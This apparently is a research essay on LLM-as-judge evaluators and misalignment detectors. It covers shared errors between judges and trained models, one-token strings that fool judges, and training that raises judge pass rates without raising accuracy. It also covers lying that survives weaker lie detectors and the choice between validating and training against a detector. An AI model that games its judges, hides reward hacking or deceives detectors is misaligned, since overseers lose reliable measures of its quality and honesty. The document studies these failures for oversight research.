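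Evaluators with different designs can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language-model judges with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels, which would make all good judges seem to err together.

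The checker can also share errors with the model whose outputs it checks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce. The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Their starting point was the formula

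(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

which they extended to take account of different wrong answers and of the models' probabilities. By this measure, mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

The researchers also found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled the judge, even when they controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. If training makes a model more like its checker, the checker may give it higher scores for that reason alone.

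### Why ordinary outputs can understate shared error

All these correlations come from ordinary outputs, but optimization produces unusual ones. Suppose the errors of the judge and checker are independent with variance 1, except that one output in 1,000 contains a trick that raises both scores by 5. The trick adds only about 0.025 to the covariance of the errors, so a test on ordinary outputs would find a correlation of about 0.02. If training then spreads the trick to every output, both scores rise by about 5 and the property doesn't improve. The formula with r = 0.02 would have predicted that only about half of the judge's gain would appear in the checker's score, but all of it does.

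*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes such tricks, which are short strings that contain no solution to the problem but often receive a positive verdict. The judges tested included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba. Few ordinary answers look like these strings, so the strings contribute almost nothing to a measured correlation.

Training can also produce less obvious shared errors. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen model answer school mathematics problems without written reasoning, judge its own answers and train on the verdicts. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its real accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then gave the model's wrong answers to judges from other model families. A Llama judge accepted 48% of them before training and 57% after, and a Gemma judge accepted 76% before and 92% after.

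A strict panel accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it. The share of wrong answers it passed rose from 44% to 55%, and the gap between its pass rates for correct and wrong answers shrank from 31 points to 9, leaving it with little ability to tell them apart. Training against the panel's verdict instead of the model's own didn't help, and it moved the scores of a judge outside the panel even further. These results are what one would expect if a panel mainly filters out errors its members don't share.

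Not every exploit transfers this well. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen models on similar problems against separate frozen judges, then gave a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled those judges. A score of 0 means the Llama judge was fooled no more often than before the Qwen models were trained, and 1 means it accepted every wrong answer. Exploits of the weakest Qwen judge scored 0.05 in one case and below zero in the other, while exploits of two stronger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36. The Llama judge seems not to have shared most of the weakest judge's errors.

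Measuring the correlation again after optimization is only a partial remedy. Once every output contains the trick, it adds the same 5 points to every score, so the errors no longer vary together and the correlation drops back to zero. Hossain and colleagues produced a related effect by reversing the reference labels on pairs where judges biased by answer order had supported the wrong answer. As they reversed more labels, the correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the group's apparent effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the decisions with the most support became less reliable.

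### Different evidence and direct measurement

If several judges all assess how convincing an answer looks, a convincing mistake can fool all of them, whoever built them. Zhou therefore required the judge to commit to its own solution before it used the model's answer, and to accept the answer only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. Asking the same judge to recompute the solution without having it commit first left the rate at 71.9%.

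This improvement is far larger than any from changing the seed or developer, and it came from the same model with a different procedure. A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptances can't exceed its own error rate, about 7% here. The method works only for problems the judge can solve and answers it can compare. It is less effective when the judge and the model make the same mistakes, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they often do.

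Direct measurement is more independent because it doesn't rely on another model's judgment. Wong and colleagues ran the real tests on each program, and Yu and colleagues compared answers with known solutions. These methods still have limits, since a program can pass every test and be wrong in a case the tests don't cover, but that error has no particular connection to what a language-model judge scores highly.

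If measuring every output directly is impractical, measuring a sample can still reveal the checker's bias. At r = 0.5, the checker in the best-of-16 example overstates the gain by about 0.62. The average of 100 direct measurements would be uncertain by only about 0.1, which is precise enough to detect that error. The sample must come from the optimized outputs, because a checker that passes the same test on ordinary outputs may still accept the new trick.

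### Choosing with a checker

Developers rarely use a checker only once. For example, they might train eight models and release the one with the best checker score. This is best-of-8 sampling, which moves the distribution of models by at most log 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2 nats. Training moves a model much further. The models in Wang's experiments had moved about 5 to 16 nats by the time their judges had become substantially easier to fool, and some of Coste and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs exceeded 150 nats.

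Using the checker to choose one of eight models can make any kind of model at most eight times as likely. If 1% of training runs happen to produce a model that fools the checker, the chance of choosing such a model is at most 8%. Training against the checker has no such limit and could produce such a model almost every time.

When a developer chooses the model that a checker scores highest, that score overstates the model's quality. If true quality and the checker's error vary equally between runs, a chosen model that scores about 2.0 above the average is only about 1.0 better. Scoring new outputs with the same checker doesn't correct this if the checker consistently overrates that model, so the developer needs a different checker for the final figure.

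A checker gradually becomes a judge if developers repeatedly use it to choose between models. If a developer makes eight variants of a model, keeps the one the checker rates best, and repeats this with the chosen variant for ten rounds in total, the limit rises to 12 nats, well within the range of Wang's training runs. The factor of eight becomes 8¹⁰, about a billion.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated system that changed only prompts, rewriting them repeatedly to raise a judge's score. The judge rewarded certain keywords, and the system ended up wrapping every explanation in a stock introduction full of them, which raised the score without improving the explanations. People can similarly overfit a judge's instructions to the examples they tune on. One judge reached 80% agreement with human labels on the 15 code directories used to adjust its instructions, but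 only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

### Is validation different from training?

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, bases an argument on this difference between choosing and training. Suppose developers have a list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals they intended. They also have a test, which 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass. Suppose also that a small change to the weights can make a failing model pass.

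If the developers add the test to the training objective, MacDermott expects misaligned models to change just enough to pass, which leaves the chance of an aligned model at about 10%. If they pick methods at random and discard every model that fails, 9% of all models are aligned and pass (0.1 × 0.9), and another 9% are misaligned and pass (0.9 × 0.1). A passing model then has a 50% chance of being aligned, and finding one takes between five and six runs on average.

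MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a phrase. The first person to succeed probably speaks French. But if a poster announces the phrase and a large prize in advance, the winner may just have looked up the translation.

The arithmetic is right, but the 50% depends on the runs being independent, and methods from the same research community tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of the methods work or that none do, which still averages 10%. A model that passes then has a 69% chance of being aligned if 20% of the methods work, and no chance if none do. Testing models until one passes therefore yields an aligned model about 35% of the time instead of 50%. If the first ten models all fail, it becomes much more likely that none of the methods work, and an eleventh model that passes has only a 19% chance of being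 aligned.

MacDermott acknowledges that real validation is also less random, because researchers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. The test may be weak too. If 1% of models are aligned and they pass only twice as often as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

MacDermott's other claim, that training against a detector is "doomed", is too strong. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, writes the odds that a passing model is aligned as

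odds(aligned | pass) = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds(aligned).

Training on the test usually lowers the ratio in brackets, since more misaligned models learn to pass. But the training can also make a model more likely to be aligned in the first place. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, a passing model would be aligned 60% of the time even if every model passed. According to the reply, a developer also may not be able to afford to discard several very expensive models.

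Experiments suggest that optimizing against a frozen judge can remove a concept or only hide it. After reinforcement learning, Cundy and Gleave's models were more honest with a strong lie detector but mostly lied with weaker ones, and only some of Wong and colleagues' penalties eliminated reward hacking. In both studies, the researchers could tell success from failure only because they had a measure of lying or hacking that wasn't used in training. A developer who trains against one detector therefore needs to keep another out of training.

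The reserved detector also adds less when it shares errors with the other evaluators. In MacDermott's example, a model that passes the first test has a 50% chance of being aligned. Passing a second test with the same pass rates and independent errors would raise that chance to 90%. If half of the misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, the chance would rise only to 64%.
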